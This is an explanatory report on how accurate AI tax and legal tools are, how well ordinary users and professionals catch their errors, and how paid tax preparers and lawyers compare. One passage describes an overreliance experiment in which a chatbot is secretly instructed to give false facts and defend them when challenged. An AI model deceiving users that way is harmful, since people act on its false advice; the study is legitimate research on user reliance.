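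Vals AI's *Tax Agent Bench* (2026) has 193 tax research questions, mostly on corporate tax, and experts wrote a list of required points for each. In September, Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest partial-credit score, 77.6%, but it got every point right on only 49.2% of questions.

One of the public questions asks whether New York and California will refund a particular tax credit to a business partner whose credit is larger than the tax due. Fable's answer scored 91%. It left out a citation to the New York statute, which would matter little to the partner. It also left out one category of California owner that cannot claim the credit at all, so an owner in that category would get the wrong answer about whether they can claim it.

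| Test | Tester | Best partial score | Best fully correct score |
|---|---|---|---|
| TaxCalcBench, GPT-6 with web search | Han and colleagues | 88.6% of lines | 66.0% of returns |
| TaxLab | DAPLab | 91.9% of fields (Fable 5.1) | 64.0% of returns (Opus 5.5) |
| Tax Agent Bench, Fable 5.1 | Vals AI | 77.6% of weighted points | 49.2% of questions |
| Harvey's benchmark, Gemini 4 Argon | Vals AI | 96.3% of criteria | 27.1% of tasks |

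The right-hand column probably overstates how often a customer would be harmed, because a task can fail on any one of Harvey's criteria, which cover formatting and severity ratings as well as deadlines and dollar amounts. But the middle column is a worse guide for someone about to sign the document, since a contract or a tax return takes effect as a whole.

### Which errors a user could see

Users without legal or tax training can catch some errors in about a minute, if they think to check. A person who searches for an invented court case or a made-up paragraph of the bankruptcy rules will not find it, and government websites list the standard deduction and the yearly limit on a British Isa. Long answers make users less likely to check. On Tax Agent Bench, the experts' own answers averaged 601 words and Fable 5.1's averaged 2,366.

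Other errors are visible, but only someone who knows the subject would recognise them. Any search will find *Casey*, so a reader has to know about the later decision to see the problem. Similarly, only someone who knows that the tax table exists would notice the $3 error. Mistakes about filing status are more expensive. NerdWallet's testers found that chatbots sometimes assumed they were filing as single and mentioned no alternative. A parent who files as single instead of head of household pays too much tax, even though the return looks complete.

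Omissions are even harder to catch, because the user has nothing to look up. One chatbot in NerdWallet's test didn't tell a first-time filer about the April deadline or the penalty for not filing. Which? found many omissions in its 2025 test of 40 questions, the same test in which ChatGPT and Copilot wrongly accepted a £25,000 Isa allowance. On legal questions, the tools often failed to mention that the rules differ between parts of the UK. Gemini advised a customer to withhold money from a bad builder but didn't suggest getting legal advice before a small claims case. Laughlin was surprised at how rarely the tools recommended a professional on legal and financial questions.

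Omissions seem to make up a growing share of errors. The failures that Magesh and colleagues highlighted were mostly false statements. Vals AI says that the typical answer on Tax Agent Bench earns most of its points but leaves out at least one required element. The two tests differ in too many ways to prove a trend. If there is one, it is bad for users, because the tools are eliminating the errors that users could catch most easily.

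### What automatic checks catch

A program can do the one-minute checks. Vals AI tests whether each source cited in a Tax Agent Bench answer leads to a real, authoritative document, and takes up to 30% off the score if the sources fail. A check like this would catch the invented bankruptcy paragraph but not *Casey*. Lawyers have long used databases called citators to see whether a later court has overruled a case. Neither kind of check shows whether a valid case supports the sentence that cites it.

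AI agents can also check citations as they work. The agents on Tax Agent Bench had a tool that returns the text of a law or regulation when given its number. Across 18 models, roughly 800 of these requests failed because the tool found no text for the citation, most often because the regulation number did not exist in that form. The agent could then correct the citation before it answered, whereas a chatbot that writes from memory gets no such warning.

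The easiest check for ordinary users is to ask a second model, but several models can make the same mistake. In 2026 the personal finance blog The Finance Buff asked the free versions of four chatbots to calculate the 2026 tax of an invented 63-year-old. The right answer was $1,640. Claude, Gemini and Grok all gave $1,910, and ChatGPT gave $325. A user who accepted the majority answer would have overestimated the tax by $270, because all three chatbots left out a new deduction for people who give to charity without itemizing.

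The blogger then told the chatbots he had heard about such a deduction. Claude corrected its answer, and so did ChatGPT, which he also asked to recheck its Social Security figure. Gemini and Grok again agreed on a wrong answer, this time $1,411. The hint helped, but a user would have to know about the missed deduction to give it.

This is only one question, but something similar happened with the question on the New York and California tax credit. Twelve of the 18 models failed it outright, and 11 of those got the same point wrong: how New York treats a partner who receives credits from more than one business. These models came from several companies and evidently shared the same weakness, so checking an answer with another company's model would often have confirmed the mistake. Agreement between models is therefore weak evidence that they are right.

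Checks work better when they rely on something other than a model's opinion. Han and colleagues' programs improved because the system compared each line with a return whose answer was already known. The researchers also had an AI agent compare 50 lines of code written by Opus 5.5 with human-written code for the same lines. The agent proved that 43 pairs would always give the same result and found inputs on which the other seven differed. Six of those differences were Opus's mistakes, and the seventh was an error in the human code, which gave some widowed taxpayers a $400,000 figure where the instructions say $200,000.

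None of these checks would find a second job that the customer forgot to mention. TaxLab, where a good agent asks about the job, comes closest to testing for this.

### How far the scores apply to real customers

Customers supply worse information than test-writers do. TaxCalcBench models start with complete and correctly labelled facts, and even TaxLab's simulated taxpayer gives the right answer when the agent asks the right question. Real people misremember facts, lose forms and misunderstand questions. A tool would therefore probably do worse on a real customer's return than on a test return of the same kind.

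Many of the tests also use work that few individuals need. Harvey's tasks come from large law firms, and Tax Agent Bench covers companies with tax departments. AI tools may do better on simpler work. In a contract-review test by micro1, the company that employs Zhang and colleagues, the best model earned 69% of the available points on commercial leases, its highest score on any of the five types of contract. But the best scores come from expensive settings. Fable 5.1 took about 29 minutes and $13 per question on Tax Agent Bench, far more time and money than a free chatbot uses for an answer.

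Answer keys contain mistakes too. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) reports an audit of RuleArena, a tax benchmark whose answer key wrongly let one line of the tax form go below zero. Correcting that one rule changed 27 of the 300 official answers, enough to move a model's score by up to nine percentage points in either direction.

*TaxEval* (2026) is an older set of tax questions that Vals AI has stopped running because scores had levelled off. A version of GPT-4o from November 2024 scored 74.5% on it, and Fable 5.1 scored 76.0%. Given how much models have improved on TaxCalcBench, the small difference seems more likely to come from flaws in TaxEval's questions or grading than from a lack of progress at tax.

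The scores also go out of date quickly. The best model on Harvey's benchmark fully passed about 7% of tasks in May 2026 and 25% in October, according to Zhang and colleagues. Part of that rise may come from changes in how the testers ran the benchmark. Even so, a score from the spring is a poor guide to the tool a customer will use next tax season, and a customer who learned last year to look for invented cases may now be checking for the wrong mistake.

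## Experiments on whether ordinary users notice errors

A user may never think to search for a court case that an AI cites, even if a search could show within a minute that the case was invented. Researchers mostly study this problem as overreliance. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) defines overreliance as relying on a language model beyond what its abilities justify, for example by accepting a wrong answer.

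Few of these studies measure how often users notice errors. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, reviewed 18 experiments and distinguished between suspecting that an answer is wrong, checking it against another source, and deciding whether to act on it. Nearly all the experiments recorded the decision, but few observed the suspicion or the checking. People can reject a wrong answer without noticing the error. Someone who distrusts every answer will also reject the correct ones, so an experiment on detection needs to include both correct and wrong answers.

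Blanchard and colleagues reviewed research on chatbots that organisations offer under their own name, such as a tax company's assistant. They found hardly any direct studies of these chatbots in real use, so most of the evidence comes from general chatbots and invented tasks.

### Trust in advice that nobody graded

In *Objection Overruled!*, Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues (2024) showed people in the UK short answers to 18 legal questions on traffic, planning and property. Each question had one answer from GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and one from a lawyer who specialised in the subject. Each participant read nine answers from each source and rated from 1 to 9 how confident they would feel acting on them.

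In the first experiment, half of the 100 participants were not told who had written each answer. They rated the AI's answers higher than the lawyers', with averages of 7.23 and 6.74, a medium-sized effect (0.55 standard deviations). The other half saw who had written each answer and rated the two about equally, at 7.42 and 7.30. A second experiment repeated the test with 78 new people, again without showing them the source, and found a smaller gap, 7.08 to 6.82 (0.37 standard deviations).

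In the third experiment, 110 people guessed whether a lawyer or an AI had written each answer. They scored 0.59, where 0.5 is chance, which means that given one answer of each kind, they would rate the lawyer's as more likely to have come from a lawyer about 59% of the time. The experiment tested whether people could recognise the source, not whether they could detect errors, and Schneiders and colleagues did not assess whether any of the advice was accurate.

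Some of the published answers suggest what a grader might have found. One question concerned a ticket under "Section 5(1)(a) of the Road Traffic Offenses law". The AI accepted that name and described an offence of causing an obstruction. The lawyer presumed the ticket referred to the Road Traffic Regulation Act 1984 and explained a different offence. In another question, a council had rejected a homeowner's metal fence. The AI advised complying, while the lawyer said a fence within the height rules needs no planning permission, except in places such as conservation areas. A homeowner who read only the AI's answer would have had little reason to think the fence might be lawful.

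In *CPAs vs. AI Tax Advisors*, Swider studied how US taxpayers relied on tax advice when preparing a simulated return. Some received advice from an AI, some from a certified public accountant, and some received none. The advice recommended a position that either lowered or raised their tax. The law was ambiguous on the point, so neither position was an error.

People changed what they reported on the AI's advice whether it raised or lowered their tax, but they followed it more readily when it lowered it. They relied on the accountant more than on the AI. If people treat wrong advice the same way, they will be least likely to question mistakes in their own favour. A tax authority has the most reason to look for those mistakes, so its checks would partly make up for taxpayers' failure to question them.

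Research on financial advice has the same gap. *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (2026) had 285 US adults rate advice written in the style of an AI, an expert or an online community. Every version had the same facts, figures and recommendation. *Trustworthy FinAInce* (2026), which also reports on 285 US adults, varied whether the label naming the source was correct, missing or wrong. These experiments can show what makes advice persuasive, but no version contained a financial mistake that the others lacked.

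### What people do with planted errors

In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) planted the errors themselves. They recruited 77 people from two universities, with an average age of 22, for three tasks: ranking 15 items by importance for survival on the moon or in a desert, summarizing a scientific article, and planning a trip to Copenhagen.

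The chatbot was secretly instructed to give a wrong ranking, 11 altered facts about the article and 20 false travel details, such as incorrect admission prices, and to defend these errors if challenged. Participants had 15 minutes for each task and could use a search engine. Software recorded every click, scroll and keystroke, and the researchers measured how much of the false information ended up in participants' final answers.

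In the trip-planning task, users who kept many of the errors copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs. More careful users did so one to three times and sometimes edited the pasted text. Careful users also tended to read the task before turning to the chatbot. In the ranking task, they read the chatbot's answer and then ranked the items themselves, while careless users went back to it for each item.

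Suspicion did not always help. Nine people in the ranking task paused and questioned the chatbot but still relied heavily on it. One participant disagreed with the ranking, discussed the reasons with the chatbot and reported that "it convinced me". Real chatbots sometimes give way when challenged, as Claude and ChatGPT did when a blogger hinted at a missed tax deduction, so this experiment may understate what a suspicious user can achieve. The behaviour patterns are tentative because the researchers found them by sorting recordings into groups, some with only a few people.

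*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people learn to distrust a bad chatbot. Participants answered 30 questions on science, logic and probability, each with two possible answers. The questions were hard enough that people in a pilot got only 47% right. Participants then discussed five of the questions with a chatbot, for up to five minutes each, and could change their answers. The chatbot argued for the right answer in all, half or none of the first four conversations. The fifth conversation measured how much participants still relied on it.

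When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, a chatbot that had always been right persuaded them 67% of the time, and one that had always been wrong persuaded them 21% of the time. Without this feedback, the figures were 38% for the accurate chatbot and 48% for the inaccurate one, which the researchers treat as no real difference. People evidently could not tell from the conversations alone which chatbot was reliable.

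People without feedback held on to their own answers, right or wrong. They resisted the good chatbot 62% of the time and the bad one 52% of the time, so their resistance to the bad chatbot is not evidence that they caught its errors.

Much legal and tax work resembles the version without feedback, because mistakes in a will or a tax return may take years to surface. Someone who uses the same tool for three tax seasons and hears nothing from the tax authority may trust it more each year, though this is weak evidence that the returns were right.

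*AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring how well lay people catch a legal error. The researchers showed 450 people in Germany a simulated social media feed with two illegal posts. Participants had to report each post and choose the legal provision it violated, with a bonus for correct choices. A third had no AI help, a third saw one suggested provision with a short reason, and the rest saw arguments for and against several provisions. In both AI groups, the help was correct for one post and wrong for the other.

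People who saw a single suggestion chose the right legal provision 86.7% of the time when the AI was right and 46.0% when it was wrong. With arguments for and against, they chose correctly 82.0% of the time when the AI was right and 74.0% when it was wrong. The AI's errors did the most harm when it favoured a provision close to the correct one, such as the law on incitement to crime instead of the law on hate speech. Errors that pointed to an irrelevant law did the least harm.

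This is a problem for users of current tools, because the tools' legal and tax answers are often nearly right. The participants also had an easier task than a tenant reading an AI-drafted lease, because they only had to recognise the correct provision among the options on the screen.

### A tool alone and a person using it

Medicine offers the clearest contrast between what a tool can do and what people get from it. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of everyday medical problems. Participants had to name conditions that might be the cause and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used whatever they would normally use at home. The researchers collected the data between August and October 2024,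 so the models are more than two years old.

When the models received the full description, they named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, and the control group had 1.76 times their odds of naming one. The models alone were right about what to do 56.3% of the time. People using them were right less than 44.2% of the time, about the same as the control group.

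The loss happened in two stages. First, people left out information. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the opening message was incomplete, and the person added more symptoms later in just seven of those. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, depending on the model. Second, people failed to pick out the correct suggestions. Only 34.0% of the conditions that the models suggested were correct, and 38.7% of the final answers people chose from them were correct.

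Those figures allow a rough estimate of how often people caught the models' errors. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which about 0.75 were right and 1.46 wrong. People listed an average of 1.33, of which about 0.51 were right and 0.82 wrong. If everything they listed came from the models, they discarded 44% of the wrong suggestions and 32% of the right ones, which is only slightly better than discarding suggestions at random.

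Today's models are much better, and some ask more questions before they answer. Bean and colleagues say it is unclear whether such improvements help real users or just widen the gap between the model's score and the users' scores. A person who doesn't know that a symptom matters will often leave it out, just as a taxpayer may not mention a second job.

The trial also casts doubt on tests that use a simulated customer. An AI playing the patient in place of the human participants named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did, and its results on each medical problem did not predict how people did. TaxLab, the benchmark in which an AI agent questions a simulated taxpayer, may therefore make AI tax agents look better than they would with real customers.

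### Warnings, source links and other aids

A general warning is the easiest aid for a company to add, but it seems to help the least. Blanchard and colleagues describe a study by Kıyak and colleagues in which medical students who saw the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes took as much of its diagnostic advice as students who saw no notice. Spearing and colleagues tested warnings and other measures that drew attention to the source of the information. These made people more sceptical of AI in general but did not reduce the influence of specific false statements.

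In *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) found that respondents to a US survey disliked general statements about AI mistakes and preferred guidance to check the results. Three of the five researchers work at Google, which puts notices about AI mistakes on its own chatbot.

More specific warnings are more promising. Blanchard and colleagues report that when Cabrera and colleagues told people where an AI system tended to fail, they got better at detecting errors in three kinds of task. For a tax tool, the equivalent might be a note next to the filing status that the tool often assumes the user is single.

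*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) compared how explanations and source links affect people's reliance on AI answers. 308 people answered difficult factual questions with help from a fictional AI called Theta, whose answers the researchers had prepared. Explanations made people rely more on Theta whether it was right or wrong. Source links made them rely more on its correct answers and less on its wrong ones. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself.

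Source links help because they make checking easier, so they should work best against errors that a quick look can expose, such as invented cases. They would do little to help users notice an overruled case or an omission.

The table lists these results alongside those of two experiments described earlier. Of the aids in the table, only feedback and arguments for and against have comparable figures.

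| Aid | When the AI was wrong | When the AI was right | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations | Relied on it more | Relied on it more | *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* |
| Source links | Relied on it less | Relied on it more | *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* |
| Arguments for and against, instead of one suggestion | Correct choices rose from 46.0% to 74.0% | Correct choices fell from 86.7% to 82.0% (may be chance) | Sekwenz and colleagues |
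| Feedback on earlier answers | Persuasion fell from 48% to 21% | Persuasion rose from 38% to 67% | Jones and colleagues |

In the last row, "wrong" and "right" describe the chatbot's record in the first four conversations. Feedback has the largest effect of any aid here, but it is the hardest to supply for a will or a tax return. Arguments for and against are more practical. A drafting tool could show them for two versions of a clause, but someone would have to make sure that at least one of the versions was good.

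A tool could also show how confident it is in its answers. Blanchard and colleagues report that highlighting words in which a model has low confidence can change what people do. Showing confidence helps only if it is a good guide to the model's accuracy. In *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, John, Singh and Panachakel (2026) gave three AI tools 60 questions on Indian contract law and asked each to rate its confidence from 1 to 10. Meta AI gave a wrong verdict with a confidence of at least 9 on 31.7% of the questions, Perplexity on 15.0% and ChatGPT on 6.7%.

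A user who trusted only highly confident answers would still have accepted 19 wrong verdicts from Meta AI. Each tool was instructed to answer like a Supreme Court judge and reach a definite conclusion, which may have made this worse.

Another option is to force people to stop and think. Buçinca and colleagues tested ways of doing this on nutrition decisions and concluded that they can reduce overreliance on AI. Liu and colleagues warn that such measures take mental effort and may lead people to reject good advice. A pause also doesn't give people knowledge they lack, so someone who has never heard of head-of-household tax filing status still won't think of it.

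### Whether real users are more careful

A reasonable objection to most of these experiments is that a student in a laboratory has little to lose by accepting a wrong museum price, while a tenant facing eviction has much more at stake and may have weeks to check the advice. Liu and colleagues say that their 15-minute limit may have encouraged people to skim.

Surveys give the objection some support. In Kelley and colleagues' May 2025 survey of 1,503 US adults, about 75% of those who answered a question on checking said they checked AI output at least some of the time. In JUSTICE's UK survey, nearly everyone who used a chatbot for a legal dispute also consulted other sources. But people who check "some of the time" may check only rarely, and a person can check an answer without finding the error.

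Experience with AI errors may make people more careful. John and colleagues also surveyed 380 Indian law students. Those who had come across fabricated citations several times rated their own checking at 4.2 out of 5, compared with 2.8 among those who had never seen one. The cause could also be the reverse, since students who check more will find more fabrications. The study was small, relied on volunteers' self-reports and did not test whether they could spot an error.

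Evidence from people with real legal problems is less encouraging. *Credible, Not Always Correct* (Owens, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026) studied how Reddit users treat legal advice from AI. A minority checked it by comparing several models, and some asked other users to judge it before acting. Others acted on advice because it looked like a lawyer's and reassured them. People who post on Reddit are probably more inclined than most to seek a second opinion, so checking may be less common elsewhere. Comparing models can also miss errors that the models share.

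*Taxpayer Behavior in the Age of AI* (Holz, Perez-Truglia and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment that gave 645 households in Dallas County, Texas, a website to help them appeal their property tax. A random half also got an AI chatbot, and 78% of them started a conversation with it. The chatbot raised the share who appealed without a human agent from 41.4% to 50.5%.

People were willing to use a chatbot when their own money was involved, and it seems to have helped them appeal. The increase was smaller among less-advantaged households. An appeal does not show whether the household noticed any mistakes in the chatbot's guidance.

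More time would probably help users find errors that a search can expose. It would help less with the problem that Jones and colleagues found, because their participants needed to know the right answer, and another hour with the same chatbot would not have given it to them. Higher stakes may also lead some people to hire a professional, which can catch errors but is not evidence that they can find errors themselves.

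### How many errors a user might catch

In the experiments that allow an estimate, the catch rate was between 40% and 75%. In the medical trial, people discarded roughly 44% of the wrong suggestions. When people were shown a single legal suggestion, 46% chose correctly despite the AI's mistake. The highest rate, 74%, required a display of competing arguments, which ordinary chatbots do not provide by default. Out of 100 errors, a user would miss 54 at the 46% rate and 26 at the 74% rate, so the display would prevent about half of the misses.

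These figures probably overstate how often users would catch errors in a contract or a tax return. Some people in the German experiment may have known the right provision without noticing that the AI was wrong. Participants also had to make a choice for each post, whereas nobody makes a customer reconsider each line of a finished return. The planted errors were mostly false statements, but current tools often leave something out. Users might catch almost none of the omissions that only a specialist would recognise.

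None of these experiments gave lay people a lease, a will or a tax return containing known errors and counted how many they found. Such a test would not be hard to run for tax, because the TaxCalcBench researchers already have returns for invented taxpayers with every line worked out. A researcher could change the filing status on some returns, remove a second job from others and leave the rest alone, then ask ordinary people to check each return against the invented taxpayer's papers before signing it. The unaltered returns would show how often people report errors that aren't there.

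## Studies of how often professionals err and miss errors

Undercover investigators have run a similar test on paid tax preparers. They worked out the correct returns in advance, then posed as customers. The results matter here because a customer who stops using a professional loses only the checking that the professional actually did.

### Undercover visits to tax preparers

More than 85 million Americans, 57% of individual taxpayers, used a paid preparer in fiscal year 2024, according to *Paid Tax Return Preparers* (2026) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress. Only about a third of the 870,000 registered preparers were accountants, lawyers or enrolled agents (who generally have to pass a three-part exam). In most states, the others need no training.

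In early 2014 GAO sent investigators to 19 randomly chosen offices of commercial tax preparers in one metropolitan area. McTigue (2014), in *Paid Tax Return Preparers*, told Congress that only two of the 19 calculated the right refund. Four more came within $52 of it, and the other 13 overstated it by $100 to $3,718.

In ten of the visits, the investigator played a waitress with cash tips, one child at home and another who lived elsewhere. In the other nine, the customer was a married mechanic whose family earned money from side jobs. Preparers left out the tips or side income in 12 of the 19 visits, although the waitress had brought up her tips herself. One preparer told her she didn't need to report tips that weren't on her employer's wage form. Two showed the mechanic his refund with and without the side income, then left the income out. Another preparer asked how often the waitress's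 older child stayed with her and was told only at weekends. After talking to the office manager, the preparer said she could claim the child anyway.

So the preparers often had the facts they needed. Of the 17 wrong refunds, 16 were too large, which fits the worry that gatekeepers are lenient about errors that favour a paying client. But preparers also missed savings for their clients. Only two of nine claimed the most advantageous sales tax deduction for the mechanic.

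They did better on routine choices. All but one correctly chose between the standard deduction and itemizing, and 17 of 19 used the right type of form.

The 19 refunds that paid preparers calculated in GAO's test were off by about $1,400 on average. In The New York Times's 2026 test, chatbots were off by more than $2,000 on average. The tests used different taxpayers, so this doesn't show that preparers are better, but it does suggest that matching some paid preparers is a low standard. GAO's sample was too small to represent the industry and included no accounting firms.

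Results were no better in a newer round of 53 visits to preparers without credentials, which the nonprofit Center for Taxpayer Rights organised in six states during the 2025 filing season (Leddy, *New Report Fuels Calls to Regulate Uncredentialed Tax Preparers*). The testers received 25 returns, and 23 were wrong. All eight returns for a self-employed person with cash income had errors, and some preparers made up deductions. According to Accounting Today's *Mystery shoppers find widespread problems at tax preparers*, preparers routinely failed to ask about the household and its income, and even those who asked got the law wrong. The Center wants Congress to regulate these preparers and chose situations where mistakes are common, so the error rate for ordinary returns is probably lower.

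### Why paid returns contain more errors than home-made ones

The IRS audits a random sample of returns to measure how well people comply with tax law. Using those audits for tax years 2006 to 2009, GAO estimated that 60% of returns done by paid preparers contained an error that changed the tax or refund, compared with 50% of returns people prepared themselves. Each estimate could be off by up to 10 percentage points.

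People with complicated taxes are more likely to pay for help, so finding more errors on paid preparers' returns would not prove that using a preparer makes a return worse. In tax year 2011, 63% of people who filed the full tax form used a preparer, compared with 41% of those who filed the simplest one.

An example with invented figures shows how much this could matter. Suppose preparers make errors on 30% of simple returns and 75% of complex ones, while people working alone make errors on 35% and 80%. Preparers then make fewer errors on both kinds. But if two-thirds of preparers' returns are complex, compared with one-third of the returns people prepare themselves, the overall error rates are 60% for preparers and 50% for people working alone, as in GAO's estimate. In reality, preparers could equally do worse on both kinds. McTigue also cautions that the client may be to blame, since preparers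 depend on what clients tell them.

### Accountants and preparers without credentials

Averages for "paid preparers" hide large differences. GAO's *Refundable Tax Credits* used random audits for 2009 to 2011 to estimate how much of the money claimed under three credits exceeded what taxpayers were entitled to. The Earned Income Tax Credit goes to low-income workers, the Child Tax Credit to parents and the American Opportunity Tax Credit to people paying for college.

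| Who prepared the return | Earned income credit overclaimed | Child credit overclaimed | College credit overclaimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified public accountants | 27.7% | 5.1% | 11.5% |
| Enrolled preparers | 26.7% | 9.7% | 24.6% |
| Unenrolled preparers | 33.6% | 17.0% | 44.5% |
| IRS-sponsored volunteers | 15.9% | 8.3% | 14.6% |
| The taxpayer | 27.5% | 9.8% | 22.6% |

On the child and college credits, accountants' clients overclaimed about half as much as people who did their own returns, a gap too large to be sampling error. Unenrolled preparers did clearly worse than taxpayers working alone. Volunteers have some of the lowest rates in the table, but also the widest margins of error. They must complete training, and the people they help must meet certain criteria and may have simpler returns.

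Accountants had no advantage on the earned income credit, possibly because the credit depends closely on income and an accountant can't correct for a cash job the client never mentions. Overclaims reached 40.1% on returns with self-employment income and 23.7% on the rest. The audits also can't separate an accountant's skill from the kind of client who hires one, such as somebody who keeps good records.

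The Taxpayer Advocate Service (2026), an office within the IRS that represents taxpayers' interests, gives more recent figures. In tax year 2023, preparers without credentials handled about 83% of the paid-preparer returns that claimed the earned income credit, but their returns accounted for about 96% of the money that auditors adjusted on such returns. That is nearly five times as much per return prepared as for other paid preparers. This ratio overstates the difference in quality, though, because the IRS chooses most audits by looking for signs of problems and sometimes audits the clients of preparers it already suspects.

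Testing tax preparers may make returns more accurate. Oregon makes paid preparers pass an exam. In an analysis of 2001 returns, GAO found that the odds that a paid preparer's return was accurate were 72% higher in Oregon than for a comparable return elsewhere. If 40% of returns were accurate elsewhere, about 53% would be accurate in Oregon. California required courses but no state exam, and its returns were less accurate than the rest of the country's. Two states are too few to prove that the exam made the difference.

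### Trials that gave out lawyers by lottery

Comparisons of people with and without lawyers have the same selection problem. Lawyers may choose strong cases, and people organised enough to find a lawyer may also be better at presenting a case alone. Greiner and Pattanayak, in *Randomized Evaluation in Legal Assistance*, reviewed dozens of earlier studies of legal representation and trusted only two, both of which assigned lawyers at random.

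The researchers ran their own trial with the Harvard Legal Aid Bureau, where supervised law students represent people who can't afford a lawyer. They used a lottery to decide which of 207 people with disputes over unemployment benefits would get an offer of help. Of those offered help, 76% won, compared with 72% of the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The offer also delayed the decision by about two weeks on average, so some people who were going to win anyway probably waited longer for their money.

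Greiner and Pattanayak suggest explanations other than poor work by the students. The callers may have been unusually capable, the issues simple, or the hearings easy to handle without a lawyer. Some people who received no offer also found help elsewhere, which would shrink the measured effect of having a representative.

With Jonathan Hennessy, they then ran two trials on evictions in Massachusetts. In the first, in a District Court, almost every tenant got help filling out two forms, one to answer the landlord's claim and one to request information from the landlord. Most also attended a class on how evictions work. A lottery then decided which tenants were offered a lawyer for the whole case.

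*The Limits of Unbundled Legal Assistance* (Greiner, Pattanayak and Hennessy, 2013) reports that the offer raised the share of people who kept their homes from about one-third to about two-thirds. It also raised the average value of the payments or rent waivers people received from 1.9 to 9.4 months' rent.

In the second trial, most cases went to a specialist Housing Court. *How Effective Are Limited Legal Assistance Programs?* (Greiner, Pattanayak and Hennessy, 2012) compared 85 people offered full representation with 99 whom the legal aid office referred to a lawyer for the day, who could help them negotiate at the courthouse. The first group received an average of 12.4 hours of a lawyer's time and the second about 1.7 hours. The trial found no significant difference in who kept their homes, the money involved or any other important outcome. With so few cases, it could have missed a modest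 benefit of full representation.

Almost no case reached the Housing Court judge until the parties had met a court employee called a Housing Specialist, who answered legal questions, looked into the facts and proposed settlements. This may have given tenants without a lawyer much of the help they lacked in the District Court. The legal aid offices also differed. The District Court office sought out and selected its clients, while the Housing Court office mostly took people who called. Greiner, Pattanayak and Hennessy also describe the Housing Court lawyers' style as "facilitative, deal-brokering" in *Randomized Evaluation*. A more combative approach might have achieved more.

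An AI drafting tool can most easily supply completed forms, and tenants in both eviction trials already had help with those. In the District Court, tenants who got correct paperwork and a class still did far worse than those offered a lawyer. The lawyers there must have helped mostly through other work, such as gathering evidence, bargaining with the landlord and speaking in court.

The District Court trial is also evidence of how well a court catches errors. Greiner and colleagues argue that when both sides have competent lawyers, the outcome is a good guide to the right result. If so, the court reached the wrong result for about a third of the tenants without an offer, despite mediation and some questioning by judges. Some of those results may have been right, since a good lawyer sometimes wins a case the tenant ought to lose, but either way the court did not make up for the missing lawyer.

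### Professionals checking AI's work

None of these studies tested professionals reviewing AI drafts, which is what hybrid services pay them to do. Reviewers risk automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's answer without checking it. They may approve an error in the draft, or overlook a problem because it isn't in the draft.

LegalZoom's attorneys, for example, receive Claude's analysis of a contract before they speak to the client. If Claude has flagged three clauses, the attorney may concentrate on those and skim a fourth that is worse. Reading the contract first would reduce this risk, but would use up some of the time the AI was supposed to save.

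Experiments that measure how many planted errors lawyers or accountants catch in AI work are hard to find. Radiologists are a useful comparison because they are highly trained and check images for a living. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues gave 27 radiologists mammograms to rate, along with suggestions that the radiologists believed came from an AI system. Some of the suggestions were deliberately wrong. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience gave the correct rating about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were correct about 20% of the time and the most experienced about 45%.

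Experience clearly helped, but even the experts were wrong more often than right when the AI gave a wrong answer. The figures may not apply to legal work, because a lawyer can look up a doubtful citation, while a radiologist has to judge from the image. They are still a reason to doubt that a licence alone protects someone from automation bias.

The best-known trial in law, *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2025), randomly assigned upper-level law students to do legal tasks with OpenAI's o1-preview, with the legal research tool Vincent AI, or with no AI. Both tools improved the quality of the work overall, but some of the work done with o1-preview contained invented material that the students had failed to remove. Work done with Vincent AI, which bases its answers on legal sources it looks up, contained about as much invented material as work done without AI.

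The choice of tool therefore affected how many errors remained after the students' review. The share of fabrications they caught can't be calculated without knowing how many they noticed and deleted. Practising lawyers have more experience and more to lose, yet courts have sanctioned some of them for filing fabricated citations.

A professional whose checking is weakened by automation bias can still be worth having. In the earlier invented example, a professional caught 70 of 100 errors, and 21 remained after the recipient also checked. If automation bias cut the professional's catches to 45, about 39 errors would remain after both checks. That is still fewer than the 63 that remained when a user who caught only 10 errors checked in the professional's place, followed by the recipient. The advantage shrinks as users get better at checking, and a user who could catch 45 errors alone, about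 the rate in some simpler tasks, would do as well as this professional. The user and the professional would still catch more together, unless they missed the same errors.

### What customers lose without a professional

The evidence that lawyers help is strongest for representation in contested cases. A tenant who uses a drafting tool instead of a lawyer in District Court may lose their home even if every form is correct. Going without a lawyer may do much less harm in a court whose staff investigate the facts and explain the law.

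There is surprisingly little good evidence that professionals ask for missing facts, which ought to be one of their main advantages over software. In undercover visits, tax preparers without credentials often didn't ask, or ignored the answer. The visits didn't test accountants, who may do better. Returns prepared by accountants overclaim the child and college credits less, but this could be because accountants ask better questions, know the rules better or have more careful clients.

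Preparers sometimes refused work. Of the 53 visits in 2025, 28 ended without a return, typically because the tester had no Social Security card for a child. That probably stops some false claims, but tax software could require the same document. Insisting on reporting income that the client has mentioned takes more independence, and most of the preparers GAO visited didn't do it. The trials didn't measure how often lawyers talk clients out of a bad case, so the evidence for that benefit is still mostly anecdotal.

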